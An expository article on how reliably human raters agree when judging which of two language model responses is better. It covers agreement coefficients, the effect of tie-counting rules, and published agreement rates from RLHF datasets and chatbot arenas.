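# How reliably people judge which language model response is better: agreement between raters, agreement with oneself, and what one comparison is worth

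## What a pairwise comparison is and how agreement is scored

A pairwise comparison is a judgment in which a person, called a rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers of large language models collect many of these judgments because nobody has written a rule that separates a good answer from a slightly worse one for every kind of request. They use the judgments to train models and to rank finished ones. Raters may be crowd workers, subject experts, the researchers themselves or visitors to a public website. Two raters often choose differently on the same pair, and the measured rate of disagreement depends on the task, the raters and how agreement is counted.

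### The task on the rater's screen

Comparison procedures vary between projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from the AI company OpenAI, paid raters chose between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then compared the two on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

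*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes comparisons made during a conversation. The rater wrote a message, read two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. The team discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, so the data contain no ties.

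An arena is a public site where visitors vote between responses from two unnamed models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known one. The visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because they saw no way to hold a large and changing public to one grading standard. An earlier OpenAI project had a related problem with hired raters. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that ratings from 1 to 10 could in the best case give more information per label, but made it hard to gauge how well a rater was doing.

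A visitor can choose A or B just by comparing the two texts, but choosing "both are bad" also requires a standard for what counts as an acceptable answer, and that standard can change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tracked 1.26 million arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and within the same pair of models that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

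### What the answers are for

To train a language model on comparisons, developers first fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They fit it so that the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a human rater chose. If the responses score r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-unit lead for A gives 73%. Developers then train the language model with reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score for each response as the reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

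Ranking uses the same curve but assigns the scores to whole models. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) gives each competitor one coefficient, and the difference between two coefficients gives the probability that one beats the other. Elo ratings, used in chess, put this on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Bai and colleagues fitted their raters' choices both ways and treated the two scales as interchangeable, with one unit of reward score equal to about 174 Elo points. The arena has used both methods and had collected over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

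### Why most pairs have one judgment

A team with a fixed budget can collect more judgments on the same pairs or spend the money on new pairs, and most teams choose new pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison "in order to maximize label throughput". Only 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a pool that other raters also saw. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a paper on training with split opinions, uses four datasets, one of which has a single judgment for most comparisons and several for a small subset. Visitors to an arena write their own prompts, so usually only one person votes on any given pair of responses. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models, has one participant per conversation, so Jha (2026) had to leave it out of a study of rater groups in *Whose Gold?*, an independent researcher's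 preprint.

Published agreement figures come from small samples of comparisons judged by more than one person. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowd workers about 63% of the time, based on about 320 comparisons. That figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, and the team suspected that the sample was a poor one because its reward model also did several points worse there than on the full test set. *RRHF* (2023), which proposes a simpler way to train on rankings, used 30 shared pairs, so its agreement rate for any two reviewers has a standard error of about 9 points.

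A few datasets have several judgments per pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. HelpSteer2 has three to five judgments per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). The training runs in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of MultiPref's four judgments for each pair, chosen at random, to imitate RLHF data, which usually have one judgment per pair.

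### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of response pairs on which two judgments favor the same response. With three or more raters per pair, agreement is usually averaged over every possible combination of two raters. If three raters split two to one, only one of the three combinations agrees, so that response pair scores one third.

Raw agreement depends partly on how many options raters have. Two people choosing at random will agree half the time when there are two options, and less often when there are more. In the 2019 OpenAI project, raters agreed with one another on 46% of summary questions. That figure is not comparable with later ones above 70%, because the 2019 raters were choosing among several texts.

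Kappa removes the floor. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the version that Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

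For two options that both raters choose equally often, the chance that both pick A is 0.5 × 0.5, and the same holds for B. P_e is then 0.5, and the formula shrinks to 2 × P_o − 1:

- 73% raw agreement gives 2 × 0.73 − 1 = 0.46
- 63% raw agreement gives 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26

A ten-point fall in raw agreement thus removes more than two fifths of the agreement beyond chance. The shortcut matches the result in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their raw agreement was 71.4%, which converts to 0.428, the same kappa that the paper reports using Joseph Fleiss's 1971 formula for several raters.

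The shortcut assumes that the two answers are about equally common. This is reasonable when the order of the responses on screen is random, but it can still be wrong. In MultiPref, Jha found that raters chose response B 1.78 times as often as response A. Two raters who both chose B at that rate would agree by chance 54% of the time, so 73% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.41.

A common convention calls kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". These labels are less informative than they seem. James cites critics who find fixed cut-offs too rigid for subjective tasks, and 73% agreement can give a kappa at the bottom of the moderate range or well inside it, depending on how skewed the verdicts are.

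### Three other coefficients

Plain kappa counts every mismatch as equally bad. Quadratic weighting, which is for answers on a scale, weights each mismatch by the square of the distance between the two answers. On MultiPref's five-point scale (clearly A, slightly A, tie, slightly B, clearly B), a mismatch between "clearly A" and "slightly A" counts one-sixteenth as much as one between "clearly A" and "clearly B". According to the textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, the resulting kappa estimates the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. A drawback for preferences is that "slightly A" against "slightly B" counts as only a quarter of the maximum disagreement, although the two raters chose opposite responses and a reward model trained on binary choices would receive contradictory labels.

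Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and any measure of distance between answers. It also handles missing ratings, so it suits projects where different people judged different pairs. With two raters, two options and no missing ratings, its value is practically the same as kappa's.

Gwet's coefficient, AC1, changes the estimate of chance agreement for cases where nearly all answers fall into one category. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on how models use remembered preferences, contains an extreme example. Two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test items were well matched; one accepted all 200 and the other 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was exactly 0, because two people who accept nearly everything would agree that often by chance. Gwet's formula estimates chance agreement at about 0.5%, which gives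 an AC1 of about 0.99. Neither coefficient is much evidence of whether the annotators could spot a bad pair, since between them they rejected only one. When two answers are equally common, AC1 and kappa are equal.

### What ties do to the figure

Ties cause more trouble in practice than the choice of agreement coefficient. In an invented example, two raters judge the same 100 pairs and may answer A, tie or B.

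| | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: tie | Rater 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: A** | 28 | 5 | 8 |
| **Rater 1: tie** | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: B** | 8 | 5 | 28 |

They name the same response on 56 pairs, opposite responses on 16, and both say "tie" on 8. On the other 20, one has a preference and the other has none. Four ways of counting, all in use in some form, give four results:

| Rule for ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
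|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie is a third answer | 100 | 64% | 37% | 0.43 |
| Half credit when only one rater says "tie" | 100 | 74% | 52% | 0.46 |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 72 | 78% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Agreement unless the choices are opposite | 100 | 84% | 66% | 0.52 |

The raters are the same in every row, but raw agreement changes by 20 points. Kappa also changes, though by less, because chance agreement changes with the rule.

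Real studies show gaps of the same size. In the RRHF evaluation, two reviewers gave the same answer on 57.7% of pairs and did not contradict each other on 84.4%. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models redraw scientific figures, an automated judge matched 72.4% of the decisive human choices but only 51–53% of all human answers when ties counted as a third class. Shared ties can also raise an agreement figure. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two annotators agreed on 247 of 350 pairs, and 121 of those agreements were ties.

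The same problem arises whenever individual judgments have to be combined into a group verdict. Jha compared the majority label of MultiPref's experts with that of its crowd workers. Each group had only two people, so many groups were split and needed a rule to settle the split. Depending on the rule, the two groups' labels differed on 36.6% to 49.8% of all pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, they differed on 23.6%. This last figure doesn't depend on the choice of rule, but it comes from the easier pairs.

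Dropping ties also removes many close comparisons, because raters tend to call a tie when two responses are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of sample sizes, discards ties and calls the result a best-case analysis. Stiennon and colleagues left out every comparison on which either side was indifferent, so their agreement rates near 73% cover only comparisons where both sides had a preference. *Aligned Machine* (2026) instead scores a tie as half a match when it compares models with human judgments of similarity.

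### Agreement with whom

An agreement rate also depends on whom or what a rater is compared with. The simplest design compares one rater with another and treats the two as equals.

Raters agree with the majority more often than they agree with each other, and part of the difference is arithmetic if the majority includes the rater's own vote. With three raters and two options, all three match the majority on a unanimous pair, and two of the three match it on a split pair. Average agreement with the majority is therefore halfway between the raters' agreement with each other and 100%. Raters who agree with each other 73% of the time match their own majority 86.5% of the time, and raters choosing at random would match it 75% of the time. Comparing each rater only with the other raters' votes removes this inflation.

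The paper on research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their choices. That figure is a useful benchmark, but a model could exceed it by always naming the response most experts prefer. Such a model would match a single expert more often than a second expert does, because the second expert is sometimes in the minority.

Agreement between raters and researchers measures whether raters apply the standard the researchers had in mind, and it depends on how a project picks its raters. Stiennon and colleagues showed trainees which summary the researchers had chosen and why, kept only those who passed a threshold of agreement, and later dismissed the weakest. Their raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. The standard errors of 2 and 4 points could easily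 explain that gap. Bai and colleagues selected raters by the quality of their writing, not by agreement, and got the 63% mentioned above. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because open conversation is also a different task from summarising. Papers nevertheless compare such figures. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models, compares its raters' 72.6% agreement with one another to the 73% for researchers judging summaries.

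High agreement with any of these parties can come from a shared bias. Two raters who both favour whichever response appears first will agree, and no coefficient in this section would reveal the bias. Agreement also differs from rater accuracy, the probability that one judgment picks the response that is better by a stated standard. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires assumptions about whether such a standard exists and how raters make errors.

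Test-retest agreement is the share of pairs on which a rater makes the same choice when shown the pair again on another day. Two raters may disagree because they want different things or because neither chooses consistently, and test-retest agreement helps distinguish these explanations.

These rates don't measure how much a developer learns from a single choice, which is counted in bits of selection. One bit is the information needed to pick out one of two equally likely options. A pairwise comparison without a tie button or a strength scale carries at most one bit, and less to the extent that the same question could have gotten the opposite answer.

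## Agreement between raters in datasets used to train language models

Most agreement rates that developers have published for their training data lie between 59% and 77%. Some measure agreement among raters and others measure agreement between raters and researchers, and the projects counted ties differently.

Besides the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, the table draws on five sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to answer questions with a text-based web browser. *Llama 2* (2023) is Meta's technical report on its chat models of that name. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of raters before proposing a way to train on imperfect reward models. *RMB* (2024) is a benchmark for testing reward models, so its pairs are not training data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*,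 Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had graduate students make new judgments on part of Anthropic's data.

| Data and year | Whose choices | Shared judgments | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Rater and rater | 10–20% of each rater's questions | Left out | 72% |
| The same | Rater and researcher | Pairs from one model | Left out | 77% |
| The same | Researcher and researcher | Pairs from one model | Left out | 73% |
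| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Rater and rater | About 100 tasks | Half credit | 73% |
| The same | Rater and researcher | About 100 tasks | Half credit | 74% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022 | Training raters | – | – | 72.6% |
| The same | Held-out raters | – | – | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Crowd worker and researcher | About 320 pairs | Weakest preferences left out | 63% |
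| *Llama 2*, 2023 | – | – | No tie option | No number for training data |
| MultiPref, in *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 | Four raters per pair | About 10,000 pairs | Middle of a five-point scale | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, in *Diverging Preferences*, 2024 | Three to five raters per pair | About 12,000 pairs | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | Trained staff and outside raters | 209 pairs | Third answer | 70% |
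| *RMB*, 2024, helpfulness | Students | – | – | 70% |
| *RMB*, 2024, harmlessness | Students | – | – | 86% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025 | Student and student | 720 pairs | Third answer | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |

A dash marks a detail that does not appear alongside the agreement figure.

### OpenAI's projects, 2020 to 2022

The highest figure from Stiennon and colleagues, 77% agreement between raters and researchers, covers only pairs in which one small model had written both summaries. They chose these pairs because researchers had labelled more of them than of any other kind. Across the whole training corpus, they estimated that raters and researchers agreed 73% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. Raters agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs that more than one of them had labelled.

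The team also measured how much extra labels would improve agreement with the researchers. On training pairs with enough shared judgments, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters matched them 77% of the time.

For each rater, the team calculated how confident a choice had to be to match the researchers' choice 80% of the time. Choices below that threshold were less useful for training the reward model than more confident ones, but the model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the raters with the poorest agreement did not help either. Low agreement on a pair is therefore a poor reason to discard the label, at least for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

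Nakano and colleagues gave raters a much slower task, with each comparison taking about ten minutes. In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy each reference was, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The steps before the verdict were usually optional. Raters judged only whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim. They did not have to research whether it was true, because the team thought independent fact-checking would be difficult and subjective.

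The researchers completed about 100 of these tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to every rater. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, almost exactly as in the summary project. But the two projects handled ties differently. Nakano and colleagues counted a comparison as 50% agreement when only one of the two people chose "equally good", which pulls the average toward 50%. If this happened on a fifth of the comparisons, for example, an overall rate of 73% would mean 79% agreement on the rest.

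Five of the project's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data. If those five agreed with the others unusually often or rarely, an average that weights all contractors equally would misstate the reliability of the labels the reward model learns from.

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. But these comparisons aren't independent, and a reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent. The team also told contractors to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. This removed some of the cases in which two people would disagree because they read the request differently, and it probably raised the agreement rate between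 training raters, which was 72.6%.

### Anthropic's conversations, judged twice

Bai and colleagues largely let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. A researcher who noticed the broken links would choose the other response. Some of the disagreement behind the 63% could therefore come from researchers and crowd workers applying different standards. Comparing crowd workers with each other would miss this difference.

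For the harmlessness half of the data, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then picked the more harmful response. In early versions they had to pick the less harmful one while still trying to provoke harm, which confused some workers enough that they made errors. The largest reward model, trained only on crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, which suggests that individual workers' choices contained errors that averaging could remove.

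Dsouza and Kovatchev took 720 pairs from this dataset, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. After a one-hour training session, 33 computer science graduate students rated the pairs. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined. Two students judged each pair and could answer A, B or no preference. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs.

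This 59% is lower than Anthropic's 63%, but the students had three answers to choose from. The paper also gives a "soft" rate of 81%, which counts a pair as agreement unless the two students chose opposite responses. They therefore chose opposite responses on 19% of pairs, and on 22% one student had a preference and the other had none. Since 20% of all answers were "no preference", both students must have given that answer on about 9% of pairs and chosen the same response on about 50%. Leaving out every pair in which either student had no preference, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives 50 out of 69, or 72%, the same as the rate between raters in the summary project.

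Anthropic had already dropped the weakest preferences, so each of the 720 pairs had seemed reasonably clear to one person. The students still had no preference in a fifth of their judgments.

The students also rated each response separately from 1 to 5, at a different time. Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a preference from each pair of scores. For these inferred preferences, the raw rate was 54%, the soft rate was 86%, and the weighted kappa was 0.38, compared with a kappa of 0.40 for direct comparison. Many developers prefer comparisons because they expect people to agree more on them than on scores. The experiment does not support that expectation, although a sample of 720 pairs could not detect a small advantage.

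### Weighted kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 show disagreement better because every pair has at least three judgments. *Diverging Preferences* reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. MultiPref raters compared two responses directly, whereas HelpSteer2 raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the HelpSteer2 scores to preferences by taking the difference between them, counting one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

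This difference in method may not explain much of the gap between the two kappas. In the student experiment, direct and inferred preferences produced nearly the same kappa from the same people on the same pairs. The students' kappa on a five-point preference scale like MultiPref's was 0.43, so that format can produce much higher agreement than MultiPref's 0.268. Differences in the prompts, the responses or the raters could also explain the gap, but their effects cannot be separated using the published figures.

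The same paper reports how common diverging preferences are, meaning pairs on which raters choose opposite responses and at least one preference is more than slight. They make up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and the researchers attribute most of them to causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style. If the preferences on both sides must be significant, the order reverses, with 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

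The more raters judge each pair, the more often at least one will dissent, even if the raters are no less consistent. Suppose that every rater has the same chance of choosing the more popular response on every pair, and that any two raters agree 73% of the time. Two raters will then disagree on 27% of pairs, at least one of three will dissent on 41%, and at least one of four on 50%. MultiPref's 39%, which comes from four judgments per pair, therefore can't be compared directly with the 19% of pairs on which two students chose opposite responses.

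Filtering can change measured agreement more than any of these choices. Nvidia dropped samples with high disagreement when preprocessing HelpSteer2, so the original release has about 10,000 pairs rather than 12,000. The agreement figure of 0.389 covers all the annotations, including those on the dropped pairs. A figure calculated on the release alone would be higher, even though the raters judged no better.

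Dsouza and Kovatchev scored each judgment from −2 (A much better) to +2 (B much better) and removed the pairs on which the two students were three or four points apart, about 13% of the total. Kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72, and they describe the remaining data as high quality. Part of this rise is automatic, because the filter removes the largest disagreements. If two people chose at random among the five answers, their kappa would be 0 on all pairs. The same filter would remove 24% of those pairs and raise kappa to 0.50.

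### Gaps that come from counting

Yan and colleagues report enough detail to recalculate their result under other rules. A group of highly educated staff with several rounds of training in annotation judged the same 209 pairs as a group hired from the general public. Raters could say that response 1 was better than response 2, the same, or worse. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the other 25.5%, one group saw a difference and the other did not.

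The paper also reports that, for pairs with a "better" or "worse" verdict, the two groups gave the same verdict on 77% and opposite verdicts on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that one group called equal. When both groups had a preference, they agreed on 92% of pairs (77/83.5).

The next table applies the same four rules to this test and to the student experiment. The first row and the students' 81% are published figures, and the rest are calculated from the published rates.

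| Rule for ties | Students, Anthropic's pairs | Staff and outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Tie is a third answer | 59% | 70% |
| Half credit when only one side says "tie" | 70% | 83% |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 72% | 92% |
| Agreement unless the choices are opposite | 81% | 95.5% |

The choice of rule changes the rate in each column by 22 to 25 points, while the headline rates in the first table span only 18 points, excluding *RMB*'s 86% for harmlessness. The rules alone could therefore explain much of the apparent ranking of the datasets. For example, Yan and colleagues' 70% is below WebGPT's 73%, but it would be about 83% under WebGPT's half-credit rule.

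Within each row, the two tests use the same rule but differ by 11 to 20 points, so the gap has to come from the response pairs or the raters. The 209 prompts included mathematics, tables and logical reasoning, where one response can be plainly wrong. The students judged open-ended conversations with no definition of quality. If each group's verdict combined several people's opinions, that would also have raised agreement, because averaging removes some individual error.

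Yan and colleagues then asked an automated rater, mainly GPT-4, to judge 85 pairs. Its verdicts matched those of the staff 64% of the time and those of the outside raters 44% of the time. They compare the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups and conclude that AI raters agree with experts less often than the outside raters do. The comparison is unfair to the AI rater because they chose the 85 pairs mainly from those on which the two human groups disagreed.

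### Gaps that come from the pairs

The best evidence on how difficulty affects agreement comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who judged pairs of summaries under one set of rules. They agreed with each other about 65% of the time when one model had written both summaries with a lot of randomness, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the Reddit post. Hired raters' agreement with the researchers ranged from 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

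Early in a project, developers compare outputs of very different quality. Later they often sample both responses from the same well-trained model. A project's agreement rate may therefore fall as its models improve, even if the raters stay the same. The 2020 figures of 72% and 73% are averages over whatever mixture of pairs the team collected.

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons as training data. For each one, a rater wrote a prompt, chose one of two responses, and marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Raters could not declare a tie. Meta states that they agreed more often when the two responses were clearly different, but gives no figure. The paper measures agreement with Gwet's coefficient for the human evaluation of the finished models, where three people judged each comparison, but not for the training comparisons.

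The nearest substitute is how often Meta's reward models predicted the choice that one rater had made:

| Strength marked by the rater | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Average | 63.2% | 64.5% |

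A model can miss a preference that every person shares, so its accuracy doesn't directly measure agreement between people. But in the bottom category the model predicts little better than chance, as one would expect if the raters were close to guessing. Anthropic's method would have removed many of these comparisons. Meta kept them and trained its models to separate the two responses' scores by a smaller margin when the preference was weak.

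Meta excluded from its safety data every example in which the rater had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed people would also find the safer response better. This exclusion would raise any agreement rate computed on the remaining safety data.

The missing agreement rate for Meta's own comparisons matters because they make up almost half of the roughly 2.9 million comparisons Meta lists from its own and public sources. The OpenAI summaries, the WebGPT comparisons and Anthropic's two datasets, whose agreement rates are known, together account for about 12%.

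Agreement also depends on what raters judge. In *RMB*, undergraduate and graduate students agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. If both answers were equally common, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.40 and 0.72. For each prompt, the students read a list of key features that a response should have, picked the five they considered most important, and then made their choice. Agreement on helpfulness was still no higher than in projects without such lists. When a dataset mixes the two kinds of comparison, its average agreement depends on their proportions, so a single rate for "helpful and harmless" data can hide a gap of this size.

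### Gaps that come from the raters

OpenAI's two summary projects differ mainly in how closely the researchers worked with the raters. In the 2019 project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the hired raters had written instructions and about 100 example comparisons to learn from. They gave the same answer as the researchers on 46% of questions about summaries and 38% of questions about the sentiment of a text. Guessing would have produced the same answer 25% of the time, which implies four options. Kappa for the summaries is then (0.46 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.28, about the same as for 64% agreement on questions with two options.

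Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters regular feedback and kept in contact with them through a chat room, office hours and occasional video calls. Raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the training corpus, a kappa of 0.46. The supervision probably explains part of the rise in kappa from 0.28, but the new models may also have contributed, because they produced different pairs to judge.

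Discussion affects agreement more than supervision does. The researchers in the 2020 project agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, and 65% to 80% of the time without discussion. The 95% figure is a poor guide to how often two people working separately would agree, because discussion can lead one person to give way to another as well as reveal an overlooked error.

In a second comparison, by contrast, raters selected by a screening test agreed with one another less often than unscreened raters. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI chose its training raters with a test that covered their agreement with researchers and their ability to recognise sensitive content. It also hired a separate group from the same suppliers, without the test, to check whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the model's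 responses. The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and the unscreened raters 77.3 ± 1.3%. Even if those margins are single standard errors, the gap is more than twice its standard error.

The paper doesn't explain why the unscreened group agreed more. The two groups may have worked under different priorities. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If the held-out raters followed the evaluation rules, they may have had an easier judgment to make, as the students in *RMB* did on harmlessness. Or the held-out group may have seen pairs whose responses differed more. In either case, the screening test could still have improved agreement, but a change in the task hid the effect.

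Agreement among experts was not above this range either. Experts who judged research reports in 2026 agreed 71.4% of the time, slightly less often than OpenAI's contractors, although the experts' task was harder because each response was a full report.

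## Agreement between raters in arenas and expert evaluations

To find out how reliable arena votes are, researchers have asked experts to judge small samples of them again.

### Why an arena vote goes unchecked

A developer that hires raters can give the same pair of responses to a second rater, compare a rater's choice with a researcher's, or dismiss a rater who does poorly. In an arena, only the visitor who wrote the prompt votes on the pair, so if the visitor overlooks an error or presses the wrong button, there is no second vote to compare with the first.

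When an expert later rates the same pair of responses and disagrees with the arena visitor who wrote the prompt, the expert isn't necessarily right. The visitor knows why they asked, how much they already understood and what they meant to do with the answer, and the expert has to guess these things from the prompt.

The operators can still look for visitors who vote strangely. Chiang and colleagues tested a method that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models, calculates how unusual it is, and combines the results over all of a visitor's votes. They tried it on 25 abusers, whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" repeated a hundred times, and 25 ordinary visitors. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged 13 of the 25 abusers and one ordinary visitor.

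The method needs many votes from the same person, but by January 2024 about 90,000 visitors had cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. It also checks only whether a person's votes fit the general pattern, so a visitor who doesn't read the answers closely but tends to pick the stronger model would pass.

### What experts chose on the same battles

Chiang and colleagues selected 160 battles (the site's word for comparisons) between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were graduate students at UC Berkeley, who judged the answers without knowing which model had written them, checked facts with a search engine, and took three to five minutes per battle.

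The visitors agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of the battles. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the battles against Llama-2-13B and 79% of those against GPT-3.5-Turbo. On average, the visitors' agreement with the experts was 14 points lower than the experts' agreement with each other for Llama-2-13B, but only one point lower for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the second expert agreed more often with the visitors than with the first expert. Chiang and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts without a right answer, and the visitors' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

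GPT-4-Turbo won 76% to 89% of these battles, depending on who judged. Two people who each preferred it that often would agree on most battles even if their votes were independent. The last column of the table gives the agreement rate expected from independent votes, calculated from the published win rates and ignoring ties.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Whose choices | Agreement | Expected from the win rates alone |
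|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Visitor and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| | Visitor and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Visitor and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| | Visitor and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% |

Judges who guessed would agree about 50% of the time, not 75%. But the table shows that the judges agreed little about which battles were exceptions, where the weaker model gave the better answer. Visitors and the first expert showed no such agreement in the battles against Llama-2-13B, and the two experts showed hardly any in those against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each observed rate has a standard error of three to five points, so only the largest differences between the columns mean much.

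The sample also provides little evidence about the votes that matter most for a ranking, those between models of similar strength. The arena deliberately shows visitors more of these battles because the winner is less certain. Raters probably agree on them less often than in a sample where one model usually wins.

### Relabelled votes on images and code

*VisionArena* (2024) covers an arena for models that take images as well as text. Three experts, all PhD students, judged 100 of its battles. When ties were left out, visitors agreed with the experts 72% of the time and the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 56% and 59%. A gap of three to five points could easily be due to chance in a sample of 100.

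*VisionArena* also compares two rankings of the models, one based on visitors' votes and the other on 516 expert labels. Their rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 means identical order. Rankings can therefore be fairly stable even when more than a quarter of individual votes would come out differently, because errors on different battles partly cancel out.

People comparing code can run it before they vote. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two programmers with more than five years' experience judged 470 sessions again. They ran and tried out every program and had ten minutes to decide. Their choices matched the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72), and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (kappa of 0.67).

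These are among the highest agreement rates for any arena, and they come from people judging work in their own profession. But the two programmers matched the original voters 83.2% of the time on average, as often as they matched each other. Professional experience therefore did not make the experts agree more with each other than with the voters, at least when the voters could also run the code. *BigCodeArena* attributes most of the remaining disagreement to people trying different things in the same program and so reaching different verdicts.

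Across the three arenas, the advantage of experts over visitors ranges from none to 14 points, and it was large in only one set of battles. In that set, the experts had to check facts, which visitors can skip. A judge's time and tools may matter as much as training, but this is a guess because no study here varied them separately.

### Expert votes in MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement under more controlled conditions. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in areas such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 of them.

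| | Ties count as an answer | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 63% | 81% |
| Follow-up question | 67% | 82% |

The 18-point difference on the first question comes from how ties are counted. The 63% covers 721 cases, and the published counts show that neither person chose a tie in 479 of them. These figures imply that both people chose the same answer in about 54% of all cases and opposite answers in about 13%. Both called a tie in 9%, and only one did in the remaining 24%. Giving half credit for that last group, as the WebGPT project did, would raise agreement to about 75%, close to WebGPT's own 73%.

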